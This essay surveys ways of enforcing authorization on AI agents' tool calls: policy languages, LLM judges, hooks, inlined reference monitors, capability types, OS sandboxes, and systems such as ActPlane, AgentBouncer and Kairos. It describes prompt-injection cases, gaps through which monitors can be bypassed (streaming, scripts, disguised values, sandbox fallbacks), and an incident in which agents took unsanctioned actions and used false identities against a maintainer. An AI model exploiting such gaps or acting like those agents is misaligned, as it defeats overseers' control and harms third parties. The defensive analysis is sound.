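ScopeGate's policy has a few fixed fields, while Progent and AgentSpec, both published in 2025, offer small programming languages for writing such rules. In Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, a rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and allows or forbids the calls that match. It can also specify what happens after a refusal, such as ending the run or giving the model an explanation so that it can try something else. Progent can have a language model write or update the policies, which Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy would exclude.

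AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. For the merchant, the trigger could be a request for the refund tool, the condition an amount over $200, and the response a pause so that a member of staff can review the request. In both languages, ordinary code evaluates the conditions, so the same call with the same facts produces the same result unless the rule's author has handed the decision to a model.

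Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, use a language model to check each proposed call against rules that an administrator writes in plain English. By default, the model also checks the call against what the user asked for, and the call must pass both checks. AEGIS also accepts policies in plain English, but a model translates them once into a fixed format that ordinary code applies.

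One of Google's sample rules forbids automated refunds above $75, so the judge should reject a request to refund an $89 order. A fixed rule is better here, because comparing two numbers requires no judgement. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example with a stronger case for a judge. A finance team's agent can send email, but its policy allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, hidden text in a document tells the agent to delete draft forecasts, and the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. A fixed rule can compare addresses, but it can't easily recognize unreleased results in the body of an email or work out what a user meant.

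However, the judge is a language model. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends trying the policies in a mode that doesn't enforce them, then using them alongside other controls. The judge's decision also depends on the conversation, which may contain an attacker's text. The comparison with the user's intent works best when a trusted user gives the instructions and the hostile text comes from somewhere else. In the merchant's case, the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted material. If an email asks for a refund to a new account, that refund matches what the "user" asked for, and only a rule about verified accounts would stop it.

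According to Pogorelec, the judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, in which the model's reply arrives piece by piece. An administrator must configure the gateway to match the address of every model interface the agents use. A developer who turns on streaming to make a chat window feel faster, or who switches to another model provider, could therefore leave an agent unchecked without noticing.

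### Why registering a hook is still opting in

One objection to central interception is that a hook the developer has to register is also an opt-in check. If nobody adds the authorization hook to LangChain's list, the dispatcher runs every tool without it. Mellafe Zuvic writes that LangChain, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit all leave this step to the developer.

One registration is still easier to get right than many separate checks. Suppose the merchant's agent has thirty tools and developers forget any given security step 2% of the time. The chance that all thirty tools are checked is about 55% (0.98³⁰) if each needs its own check, and 98% if a single hook covers them all. The average number of unchecked tools is 0.6 in both cases, because a missing hook exposes all thirty at once. The main advantage of the hook is that the mistake is easier to find. One test that sends a forbidden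 call to any covered tool will reveal a missing hook, whereas separate checks need thirty tests, and somebody has to remember to add another for each new tool.

This advantage depends on how many registrations a system needs. OpenAI's tool guardrails give little of it because the developer attaches one to each tool. LangChain needs one registration per agent, and AEGIS needs one line per program. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an administrator can impose hooks on a whole organization. According to Armadillo, an unofficial guide, users cannot disable these managed hooks through their own settings, and the administrator can block every other hook. A gateway can cover a whole network with one installation if agents cannot bypass it.

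A framework could remove the registration step by including an always-on enforcement point that denies any tool without a policy. If the merchant's colleague added the voucher tool without a policy, the framework would deny the call on the first test run, and the colleague would discover the omission before any customer or attacker had used the tool.

Such a default would break existing applications after an upgrade until their developers wrote policies. It would also require developers to write useless policies for agents that only read public documents. Some developers would respond with a rule that allows everything, which would restore the old behaviour, but a reviewer searching the code can find such a rule more easily than a missing check.

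Default deny also doesn't guarantee that the policy for a tool is complete. ScopeGate denies any tool the policy doesn't list, but for a listed tool it restricts only the arguments the policy names. If the merchant's developer lists the refund tool and sets the ceiling but forgets to limit refunds to verified accounts, ScopeGate will allow a $150 refund to a thief. A framework could refuse to load a policy until the developer has restricted each argument or explicitly marked it as unrestricted. This would help little with the shell tool, because its only argument is a command that can contain a whole program.

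## The case for building the check into the code that runs

A check at the dispatcher can inspect a shell command, but the text of a program does not reliably show what the program will do. A third option is to have a trusted tool modify the program before it runs. The tool inserts a check before every operation the policy covers and ensures that the program cannot reach the operation without running the check. This is called an inlined reference monitor. It works even if the program's author forgot the check or is an attacker.

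Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, gave two reasons for merging the monitor into the program instead of keeping it in a separate region of memory. Switching between the two takes time, and a separate monitor can act only on events that hand control to it. An operating system gets control when a program makes a system call, so it can enforce rules about files but not about refunds. A check inside the program can refer to any operation that the program's code identifies.

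To use this approach, the merchant could replace the shell with a tool that runs short programs the model writes. One program might search the server logs, look up a customer's file and email a courier.

### Software fault isolation

The technique began as a way to contain bugs. The database system Postgres let users add their own data types, written in C, and loaded that code into the same memory as the database, so a mistake in one extension could corrupt everything there. Running each extension as a separate process would prevent this, but the database calls extensions very often, and calls between processes are slow. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) reports that a round trip between processes took about 205 microseconds on the test workstation. The paper's method reduced the time for a call into isolated code to 1.1 microseconds by keeping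 everything in one process and rewriting the extension's code.

The method gives each untrusted module its own segments of memory, one for code and one for data. All addresses in a segment begin with the same bits. Suppose, in decimal for simplicity, that every address in a module's data segment begins with 47. Before each instruction that writes to memory, the rewriting tool inserts two instructions that clear the first two digits of the target address and set them to 47. A stray write to 913310 then lands at 473310, where it can damage only the module itself. The tool treats jumps the same way, so the module can't run code outside its own segment.

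A hostile module could try to jump straight to the write instruction and skip the two instructions before it. To prevent this, Wahbe and colleagues reserved a few registers, the processor's storage slots, for the inserted code. Every risky write has to take its address from a reserved register that always holds an address inside the segment. If the module jumps past the check, the write uses the safe address already in the register.

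When the system loads the module, a separate verifier rejects it if the code breaks these rules, so the compiler that inserted the checks doesn't have to be trusted. The tool also replaces direct system calls with calls to trusted code, which checks whether each system call is safe.

The extra instructions slowed a set of test programs by about 4% on average. They covered only writes and jumps, so a module could still read any memory in the process. Covering reads as well raised the average slowdown to 22% on one machine and 18% on the other. The merchant would need this slower version if the payment key were in the same process, because a thief only has to read the key to steal it.

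Wahbe and colleagues designed the method for RISC processors, which have simple, uniform instructions, and expected it to extend to other kinds. McCamant and Morrisett later wrote in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the original technique works only on RISC processors, and that most other earlier work was either insecure or described in too little detail to judge. So a plan to insert checks everywhere can fail because of details of the processor that runs them.

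### A security automaton for the merchant

Fault isolation enforces one fixed rule about memory. To enforce other rules, the rewriting tool needs a precise way to express them. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* defines one, called the security automaton. It has a set of states *Q*, a set of initial states *Q*₀ ⊆ *Q*, a set of input symbols *I* that represent the steps a program can take, and a transition function δ: *Q* × *I* → 2^*Q*, which gives the states each step can lead to. The automaton reads the program's steps one at a time. If a step leads to no state, the automaton rejects it and the monitor halts the program before the step happens.

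Suppose the merchant's rule is that a program may send no outside message after it has read a customer file. This is a version of Schneider's own first example, which forbids sending after reading a file. Two states are enough:

| Current state | Next step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read a customer file | Exposed |
| Clean | Anything else | Clean |
| Exposed | Send an outside message | None, so the program halts |
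| Exposed | Anything else | Exposed |

In an allowed run, the model's program reads a server log, emails the courier, opens a customer's file and saves a draft reply. The automaton starts in "clean", moves to "exposed" when the program opens the file, and stays there. In a refused run, the program opens the customer's file first, so the automaton is already in "exposed" when the program reads the log and tries to email the courier. Reading the log doesn't change the state, but the table has no next state for the email, so the monitor stops the program before the email is sent.

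The second program may have been harmless, since the email to the courier might have contained nothing from the customer's file. The merchant wants to keep customer data from getting out, and the rule is stricter than that requires. Schneider showed that this kind of monitor can't enforce the merchant's exact policy. An email reveals something about the file if a different file would have led to a different email, but a monitor observes only the run that happens, so it can only enforce a stricter rule and accept some false alarms.

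With an agent, the model might run one program that reads the file and returns its text, then write a second program with that text typed into an email. If each program starts in the "clean" state, the monitor will allow both. The merchant would have to keep the automaton's state for the whole conversation, because the model carries the data from one program to the next.

### What a monitor that can only halt can enforce

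Schneider's broader result is that any monitor that works by watching a program's steps and halting it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some particular bad thing never happens. The result applies to operating system kernels, firewalls and hooks at the dispatcher.

The argument rests on what a monitor can know. It observes one run, so the policy must judge each run separately. It can't see the future, so it has to stop any run that is currently in violation, even if later steps would have put things right. It must also reach its verdict after a finite number of steps. A policy Γ, considered as the set of acceptable runs, meets these conditions only if every unacceptable run σ has some point *i* after which no continuation τ can repair it:

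σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of the run. The merchant's $200 ceiling qualifies because no later step can undo the breach once a $4,500 refund has gone out. A rule that every valid complaint eventually leads to a refund does not qualify, because the refund could still come, however long the customer has waited.

Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. A merchant's promise to issue refunds within five days is a safety property because a breach occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent the breach because it cannot stop time from passing.

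Nearly all authorization rules of the kind the merchant needs are safety properties, so the result excludes few of them. It does mean that moving a monitor from the dispatcher into the program does not by itself let it enforce a new class of policy. A tool that analyzes the program's text before it runs can enforce policies that a monitor can't, because the text describes every possible run. Schneider and colleagues pointed out that a type system, the part of a programming language that checks which operations apply to which values, can rule out information leaks that no monitor can.

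### How SASI inserts the check

Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, combined the automaton with fault isolation. They built two prototypes, one for Intel's x86 processors and one for the bytecode that Java compilers produce. For the merchant's rule, the Java version would work as follows:

1. The policy's author writes the automaton and defines its events. A file read might be any call to the `read` method of Java's file input class, and a send any call to the `write` method of its network output class.
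2. The rewriter places a copy of the whole automaton in front of every instruction in the program.
3. It works out which transitions could apply to the instruction that follows and deletes the rest. In front of an addition, for example, nothing remains.
4. It turns whatever is left into ordinary code.

After these steps, the relevant part of the program looks like this:

```
state = EXPOSED                  (inserted)
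read the customer file
...
if state == EXPOSED then halt    (inserted)
send the email
```

The program must not be able to change `state`, jump over the inserted lines, alter its own code, or load new code that has no checks. On x86, SASI enforces a memory rule like that of Wahbe and colleagues, which also protects the inserted code. In the Java prototype, the type system provides most of this protection. The program can't refer to the new variable, and it can't jump to the inserted instructions because the rewriter gives them no labels. The policy must still forbid the program from loading classes at run time or inspecting its own structure, since either could let it bypass the check.

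Java already had a security manager, which its library called at points that Sun's programmers had chosen by hand. Erlingsson and Schneider reproduced those checks with a specification about four pages long and measured no significant difference in overhead. They could add a check at a new point by editing the specification, whereas Sun would have had to release a new version of Java. Their paper *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (2000) used inlined monitors to enforce Java's rule that access depends on the chain of callers behind a request. One of the two versions performed competitively with Java's own. The x86 prototype was slower, and its memory checks made three test programs take 1.4 to 3.6 times as long.

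The x86 tools had about 5,000 lines of code, while the supervisor that Anderson considered too large to verify had at least 200,000 instructions. But the x86 tools relied on one compiler's conventions, which made that compiler part of the trusted computing base. To avoid this, Schneider and colleagues proposed that a rewriter produce a proof along with the program, so that only a small proof checker needs to be trusted. One existing checker was about six pages of C.

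Despite these results, Erlingsson and Schneider did not think either prototype could become a practical tool. Their policy language could not store text, so a rule requiring the account paid to be the one verified earlier would have been awkward to write. The x86 code also contained almost no trace of the application's own concepts, so a policy writer had to reconstruct even a function call from patterns of instructions. Erlingsson and Schneider considered the Java approach more promising, and a second generation of tools, PoET/PSLang, built on it with a policy language that was easier to use.

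This approach can still miss actions if the policy defines events too narrowly. SASI examines every instruction, but it recognizes a send only if the policy defines that instruction as one. Schneider warned that a program might have many ways to send messages, with some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition must include them all. In the merchant's case, a program could send customer data outside without touching the network by writing it to a folder that another process uploads. Even known events are harder to find in modern languages, because a call to one method may run another that replaces it, and the rewriter has to account for that. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, describe complete mediation in such languages as "non-trivial".

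The policy's author can therefore still forget a way of sending, but one correction to the definition fixes every program the rewriter processes afterwards.

### Monitors that suppress or insert actions

Halting a support agent because it attempted one bad email is a blunt response. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) classifies monitors by how they can intervene. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, and an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all three.

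They required any such monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the policy. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, since a monitor that blocks everything is sound.

If a monitor must pass each valid action on before it considers the next, and the program could do anything, then a monitor that can suppress or insert actions can enforce only safety properties, the same as one that can only halt the program. To enforce other properties, it would have to repair a run that currently breaks the rule. But the program might have repaired the run itself one step later, and then the monitor would have altered a valid run.

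The additional powers help when different sequences of actions can count as equivalent. Suppose every refund needs a ledger entry, either before or after it, and duplicate entries are harmless. If a program requests a refund before writing an entry, a monitor that can only halt the program must either allow the refund, though the program may stop without ever writing the entry, or halt a run that may have been valid. An insertion automaton writes the entry itself and then allows the refund, which is safe even if the program writes its own entry later.

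This works for ledger entries but not for payments. The model's program may need the payment company's confirmation before it can continue, so the monitor can't hold back a refund while it waits to see what the program does next. The monitor also can't insert an action that requires a password or key it doesn't have. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2015) account for such differences by arranging actions according to how much control the monitor has over each. For example, the merchant's monitor can suppress an outgoing email but can only observe that a customer's email has arrived.

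Agent frameworks usually block a forbidden call and report the refusal to the model, which can then try something else. This is more useful than ending the conversation, but Schneider showed that letting a monitor notify the program instead of halting it doesn't enlarge the set of policies the monitor can enforce.

### Agents that write their plan as a program

Inlined monitors need a program to work on, and agents increasingly supply one, because the model writes a short program that combines several tool calls with loops and conditions, and the framework runs it. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model's program in a custom interpreter that checks each call and the flow of data between calls. An interpreter carries out instructions one by one, so it can apply a check at each step without rewriting the program. Schneider and colleagues had observed that an interpreter can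 reproduce any check that hardware or a kernel makes, and that only its speed remains in question.

A stricter option is to use a language that can't express an unauthorized call. In most languages, any line of code can open a file or a network connection by naming it. In a capability-safe language, the code needs a capability, which is an ordinary value, such as a file handle, that grants access to one thing and can't be forged. Hardy proposed much the same remedy for the Tymshare compiler.

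*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents with TACIT, a tool server built on the programming language Scala 3. When the model sends a program to TACIT, the Scala compiler checks it against the rules, and only a program that passes will run. The program can reach files, other processes and the network only through TACIT's library.

The compiler records in the type of each value which capabilities that value can use. A function whose type lists none is pure, meaning that it can compute a result but can't write a file or send a message. TACIT uses this to protect confidential data, which it places in a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the contents, but only a pure one. If the merchant's complaint files came wrapped in this way, the compiler would treat these two lines differently:

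```
complaint.map(text => countWords(text))             accepted
complaint.map(text => { mail.send(text); text })    rejected
```

The second function uses `mail`, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. Even in the first case, the result stays in the wrapper, and neither the program nor the model can read it without a separate permission. The compiler tracks where the data goes, while the two-state automaton records only that a read has occurred. A program can therefore read a customer's complaint and then email the courier about something else, which the automaton does not allow.

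Ordinary Scala has features that would break the tracking of a program's capabilities, such as forced conversions between types. TACIT's "safe mode" forbids them and blocks any library function that isn't safe. A library's author can mark a module as safe when the compiler can't confirm it, but the guarantee then depends on the author being right. Runtime errors can also leak information, and since the compiler can't rule them out, TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values.

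In tests, Odersky and colleagues found that agents could write such code with no significant loss in task performance, while the type system reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects. This answers the worry that models would struggle with an unusual and demanding language.

The merchant's agent would still be hard to fit into this scheme because it has to answer customers, and an answer about a complaint contains some of the complaint. If complaints are classified, the agent can have a second model with no tools draft the reply inside the wrapper, but a staff member with permission to open the wrapper would have to send it.

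The compiler also can't determine which accounts will be on the verified list when the program runs, so the library's refund function would have to look that up then, as ScopeGate does. TACIT limits the model to the capabilities the merchant has granted, but it doesn't stop a hostile email from influencing the model. Such an email can still lead an agent with the capability to refund any verified account to refund the wrong one.

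### Verifying the code inside the tools

TACIT checks the program that the model writes. The tools an agent calls are also programs, and their descriptions may omit some of what they do. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, while its code also reports usage statistics over the network. A check at the dispatcher would approve the file write but would not detect the usage reporting.

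The approach begins with static analysis, which examines source code without running it and considers everything the code could do. The analysis lists each tool's effects on files and the network. The list may show that a tool writes files, but the path is usually known only when the call arrives, so a policy based on the list alone would have to forbid the tool or allow it to write anywhere. Developers therefore wrap each effect in a small sandbox, a replacement for the ordinary library function that checks the actual path or address against a policy sent with the call.

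Developers must add the wrapper themselves, but safety doesn't depend on their remembering to, because a second analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandbox and that nothing in the tool modifies the policy before it reaches the sandbox. If a developer forgets a wrapper, the analysis reports an unprotected effect, and the agent's side refuses the call unless its policy explicitly allows that effect.

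Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on a real tool server for programmers, written in Rust. They used three scenarios, each with a harmless version and a version that had an unwanted effect, such as publishing a project that contains a secret key. A single sandbox around the whole server, with one fixed policy, let two of the three unwanted effects through and blocked one harmless task. Static analysis alone stopped all three but blocked one harmless task. The combination handled all six cases correctly.

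The designers chose the six cases themselves, so the results can show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail in use. The experiment also assumed that each request already had a correct policy, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that writing such policies by hand is laborious. If the server is on another machine, the agent's side would also need proof that the server is running the analyzed code, which requires special hardware. Many tool servers are written in Python or JavaScript, where reliable analysis is considerably harder than in Rust and would reject more legitimate calls.

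### Code that the rewriter never processes

When code passes through the rewriter, compiler or interpreter, nobody has to remember to add a check at each call. The tool processes every new program in the same way, whether the merchant's developer, a colleague or the model wrote it. Code that runs outside the tool isn't protected. For example, any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol can connect to TACIT without modification, but TACIT checks only the programs that the agent sends to it. If the merchant adds TACIT and leaves the old shell tool in place, an injected instruction can lead the agent to use the shell instead.

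Bringing the shell inside the boundary would take the merchant great effort. A shell command starts other programs, such as `curl` or a database client, that someone else has already compiled. A rewriter would have to process each of them and any program they start. A compiler can establish that the model's program is allowed to start another process, but not what that process will do.

The rewriter can't add checks to remote services for a similar reason. When a program sends the order server a cancellation request, the refund happens in code that the merchant's rewriter did not modify. Adam and colleagues use sandboxes to limit which internet domains a tool may contact, but they note that one domain can offer both harmless and harmful operations. For example, reading a social media post and publishing one may both go to the same domain.

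Many agents also don't write programs. The merchant's original support agent emits one refund request, waits for the result and then decides what to do next. This leaves no program to rewrite or type-check, and an interpreter that receives one call at a time does the same job as a hook at the dispatcher.

When a tool has to run a shell command, Adam and colleagues' prototype switches from analyzing code to controlling the process from outside. It gives the command a temporary copy of the file system, checks the changes against the policy when the command exits, and sends the command's network traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. These controls work on programs written in any language because they don't require changing the program's code.

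## The case for confining the agent with the operating system

A program can compute in its own memory unaided, but it needs the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The kernel can therefore refuse any of these actions without relying on the developer, the framework or the model. When the merchant's agent runs a shell command that starts `curl`, the kernel handles the request for a connection just as it would handle one from the refund tool.

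*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that commits code to a repository. A hook can block `git commit` when the agent requests it as a tool call. If the agent puts the same command in a script and runs the script later, the hook may receive only the script's name, but the kernel still has to start the `git` program.

A sandbox also limits the harm from a failure, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible harm grows as people give agents more access.

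All of this applies only to the agent's own machine. When a remote order server cancels an order and returns the money, the merchant's kernel handles only a network connection.

### What each mechanism can refuse

Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, can refuse a system call based on its type and simple numeric arguments. It could stop the merchant's log-searching shell from opening any network connection. It can't distinguish one file from another, because the path is in the program's memory, which the filter can't read. But the filter can pause a call and pass it to a supervising program that can read the path.

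Landlock, another Linux feature, does distinguish between files. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page, its rules restrict the process that adopts them and every process it starts afterwards. They cover directory trees, network ports and, in newer versions, some administrator privileges. The merchant's shell could be allowed to read the log directory and nothing else. The network rules are coarser because they specify ports, not destinations, so a rule that allows port 443 allows nearly every website.

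A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. It blocks access to things by leaving them out, so a payment key that isn't in the container can't leak from it. But the processes still share the host's kernel, and a bug in that kernel may let a hostile program out. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post about Anthropic's article of the same name, notes that Claude.ai uses gVisor. A small virtual machine, or microVM, goes further and runs a complete kernel of its own on virtual hardware. In Saltzer and Schroeder's picture, these are thicker walls, but they don't give the guard at the door any more information for deciding whether to allow a refund.

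Under default-deny egress, the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, which refuses every host that isn't on an allowlist. If the proxy forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, it can read only the host name, so it can't filter on anything else in the request. A proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic can also read each request's URL, method and body, and could in principle distinguish a $45 refund from a $4,500 one.

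### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code has an operating-system sandbox that was off by default as of October 2026. The developer turns it on with a command or a setting, so for most users it is another opt-in check. An administrator can require it across an organization. When the sandbox is on, shell commands and the processes they start can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added. They can still read almost the whole computer, including files of passwords and keys, unless the developer lists those files as blocked. No network domains are permitted at first, and in the ordinary interactive mode Claude Code prompts the user about each new one.

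The sandbox covers shell commands only. According to Anthropic, Claude's own file tools, local tool servers and hooks run outside it. If the merchant used this sandbox, it would confine the shell, but the order server would keep its full access. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a similar wrapper to put everything behind one boundary.

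Two other defaults can leave a shell command unconfined. If the sandbox can't start, because a package is missing or the machine runs native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but if the user has already written a rule allowing `curl` commands, `curl` can run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A separate setting turns off each fallback.

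OpenAI chose the opposite default for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on from the start, with network access off and writes limited to the project's workspace, which includes temporary directories. Inside the workspace, the repository's history and Codex's configuration stay read-only. On Linux, Codex combines seccomp with bubblewrap, a tool that runs a command in a container-like environment. Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. The user can have a reviewing model answer those requests instead.

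In the cloud version, secrets are available while a set-up phase installs the project's dependencies. Codex removes the secrets before the agent begins work, and the agent runs offline unless the user enables internet access. The weak spot is network access on a local machine. Once a developer turns it on, commands can reach any host unless a separate setting, also off by default, limits traffic to chosen domains. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company doesn't allow such open access in its own deployment, where a managed policy lists the expected destinations and unfamiliar ones need approval.

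### Kernel rules that follow data

These sandboxes apply fixed limits to files and hosts. Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, enforces rules about sequences of actions and the movement of data. A rule names a source (a program, a file or a network address), an operation, an effect, and a reason that the agent receives if the rule fires. It may also set a condition on order, such as allowing a commit only if tests have passed since the last edit. ActPlane compiles the rules into tables that a small program inside the Linux kernel checks as operations occur.

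The kernel program tracks data by attaching labels to processes, files and network endpoints. Suppose the merchant labels the customer files and bars labelled processes from opening outside connections. A program that reads a customer's file acquires the label, and so does any file it then writes. If the model runs a second program to read the copy, that program is labelled too, and the kernel blocks its connection. The two-state automaton in the Java rewriter would have restarted with each program. However, labels accumulate, and an agent that works for long enough may be unable to do much. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process, which clears the inherited labels.

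A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process after the operation, and "notify" sends the agent a message and lets the work continue. Only "block" is mediation in the strict sense, because a forbidden write may already be on disk by the time the kernel kills the process.

ActPlane's most unusual feature is that the agent writes some of the rules. Zheng and colleagues found that most of the policies in projects' instruction files depend on facts about the project or the task, such as which command runs the tests, and the agent is well placed to know them. Letting a possibly hijacked agent write policy sounds reckless, but it can only add restrictions. Each group of processes belongs to a domain *D*, and

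policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

so a domain keeps every rule of its parent and may add its own. A checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would loosen an inherited rule. If the merchant loads a rule before the agent starts, an injected email can at worst persuade the agent not to restrict itself further.

Zheng and colleagues tested compliance with 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, they had a model write two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it, directly, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file that triggered the forbidden action. They counted a case as correct if an agent that broke the rule returned to compliance, or if an agent that obeyed it finished without interference. ActPlane got 75.8% of the 190 cases right, while three defences that check tool calls got between 45% and 49%. Most of the gap came from indirect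 violations, which the tool-call defences often missed.

ActPlane's score depended as much on explaining refusals to the agent as on enforcing rules in the kernel. A version that refused actions without giving a reason detected almost as many violations, 75% against 77%, but scored only 53.7% against the full version's 75.8%, because the agent usually didn't correct itself after a bare error. The 75.8% therefore partly measures how well agents act on explanations. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules, mainly because the model that translated the rules had made them too broad.

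A second test used 361 workplace tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 of them. With ActPlane, the kernel stopped 78 of those (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The test was easier than the merchant's problem in one respect, because a model wrote each policy in advance from a task description that included the unsafe request. When the request is hidden in an email that arrives later, the policy writer can't see it in advance. The 28 cases that the kernel failed to stop included uploads and database changes inside a separate service, much like a cancellation at the merchant's order server.

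ActPlane added little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9%. A Linux kernel build, which puts a much heavier load on the file system, took up to 8.4% longer with 100 rules.

### A model that judges system calls

ActPlane needs someone to write a rule before the action occurs. AgentBouncer asks a language model about actions that nobody anticipated. It uses a seccomp filter to pause system calls that involve files, programs, processes or the network, and passes each one to a supervising program, which works through these steps:

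1. If the model has already ruled on the same request during this task, the earlier decision stands.
2. If the request matches one of 60 standing permissions, such as reading system libraries, the call proceeds.
3. If the model has approved a whole directory or web address that contains the target, the call proceeds.
4. Otherwise the model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request, and judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it.

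An unsafe request always fails, and the less necessary a request appears, the surer the model must be that it is safe. Network traffic goes through a decrypting proxy, so the model judges the full address and body of a web request as well as the connection. The shortcuts that settle decisions without the model are essential, because one programming task produced about 28,000 decisions on average, of which only 7.8 reached the model.

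In the main example in *AgentBouncer*, an attacker supplies a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a patch as advertised but also tries to delete a system file that holds group passwords. The tool call contains no sign of the deletion. AgentBouncer let the tool run and blocked only the system call that would have deleted the file, and the agent finished its task.

The evaluation combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them: an instruction injected into the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a repository whose tests set off the attack. Without a defence, 99.4% of the 340 attacks succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 10.6% succeeded, and the agent solved about as many programming tasks as before (72.9% against 71.5%). A competing monitor, AgentSentinel, which inspects events after they occur and kills the offending process, let 33.8% of the attacks through. In 24 cases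 it killed the process only after the attack had taken full effect, which is good evidence for requiring a decision before the action.

Most of the successful attacks did things that aren't clearly harmful, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Some showed a gap in the model's input. When a command would write to a shell start-up file, the model sees the destination but not the content, and 5 of the 20 attacks of that type succeeded. Text in the task description can also persuade the model. Attacks that added such text succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. All the attacks came from a fixed set, and nobody rewrote them to suit the model judging them.

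AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a task that otherwise took about a minute. That delay may be tolerable for a background programming job but would be slow for a customer waiting for a reply.

When the model was removed and every unfamiliar request refused, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. This is weaker evidence against fixed policies than it looks, because the 60 permissions didn't include writing to the project's own files. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex allow that, so they are much less restrictive than the version in this comparison.

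### One boundary around the whole agent

Kairos puts the model's framework, its tools and every process they start inside a microVM. Apart from the connection to the model provider, which the design assumes is trustworthy, the agent can affect the outside world only through its working directory, the network and the terminal where it talks to the user. The monitor runs on the host and covers all three. This works for a closed-source agent and doesn't have to be redone when the vendor updates it.

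*Kairos* distinguishes confinement from authorization. Confinement means that nothing leaves the microVM unless the monitor releases it. This holds even if the agent is entirely hostile, provided the virtual machine and the monitor have no exploitable flaws. The design doesn't guarantee authorization, which means releasing the right things. The monitor refuses whatever the operator's rules forbid. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a source the operator trusts and its data is allowed to go to that destination. Everything else goes to a person or a second model, and the monitor can hold some of these actions while the agent continues working.

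For example, if the merchant declares the list of verified accounts a trusted source, the monitor can trace a refund's destination to a trusted source when the agent read the account number from that list, but not when the number appears only in a customer's email. The monitor traces values by matching text, so a compromised agent can defeat the tracing by disguising a value, although it still can't send anything out except through the monitor.

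On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without a defence. When the attacker kept rewriting the injections, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, down from 52.4%. A strict version that refused everything it couldn't justify under the policy showed no security gain beyond the noise of a single run, and completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. On a test with more open-ended tasks, even the full version reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 55.5% with no defence to 37.1%.

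These results support the decision procedure more than the boundary. The tests simulated their tools in memory, so there was no microVM to watch, and an adapter passed each tool call directly to the monitor. The policy could therefore specify which argument of a tool named the recipient. At the real boundary, the monitor would have had to infer the recipient from a file operation or a web request. In separate measurements, the isolation added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

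### Actions that a sandbox permits

The main objection to relying on a sandbox is that an agent can still misuse whatever the sandbox lets it reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documents such misuse in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, each inside a virtual machine. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

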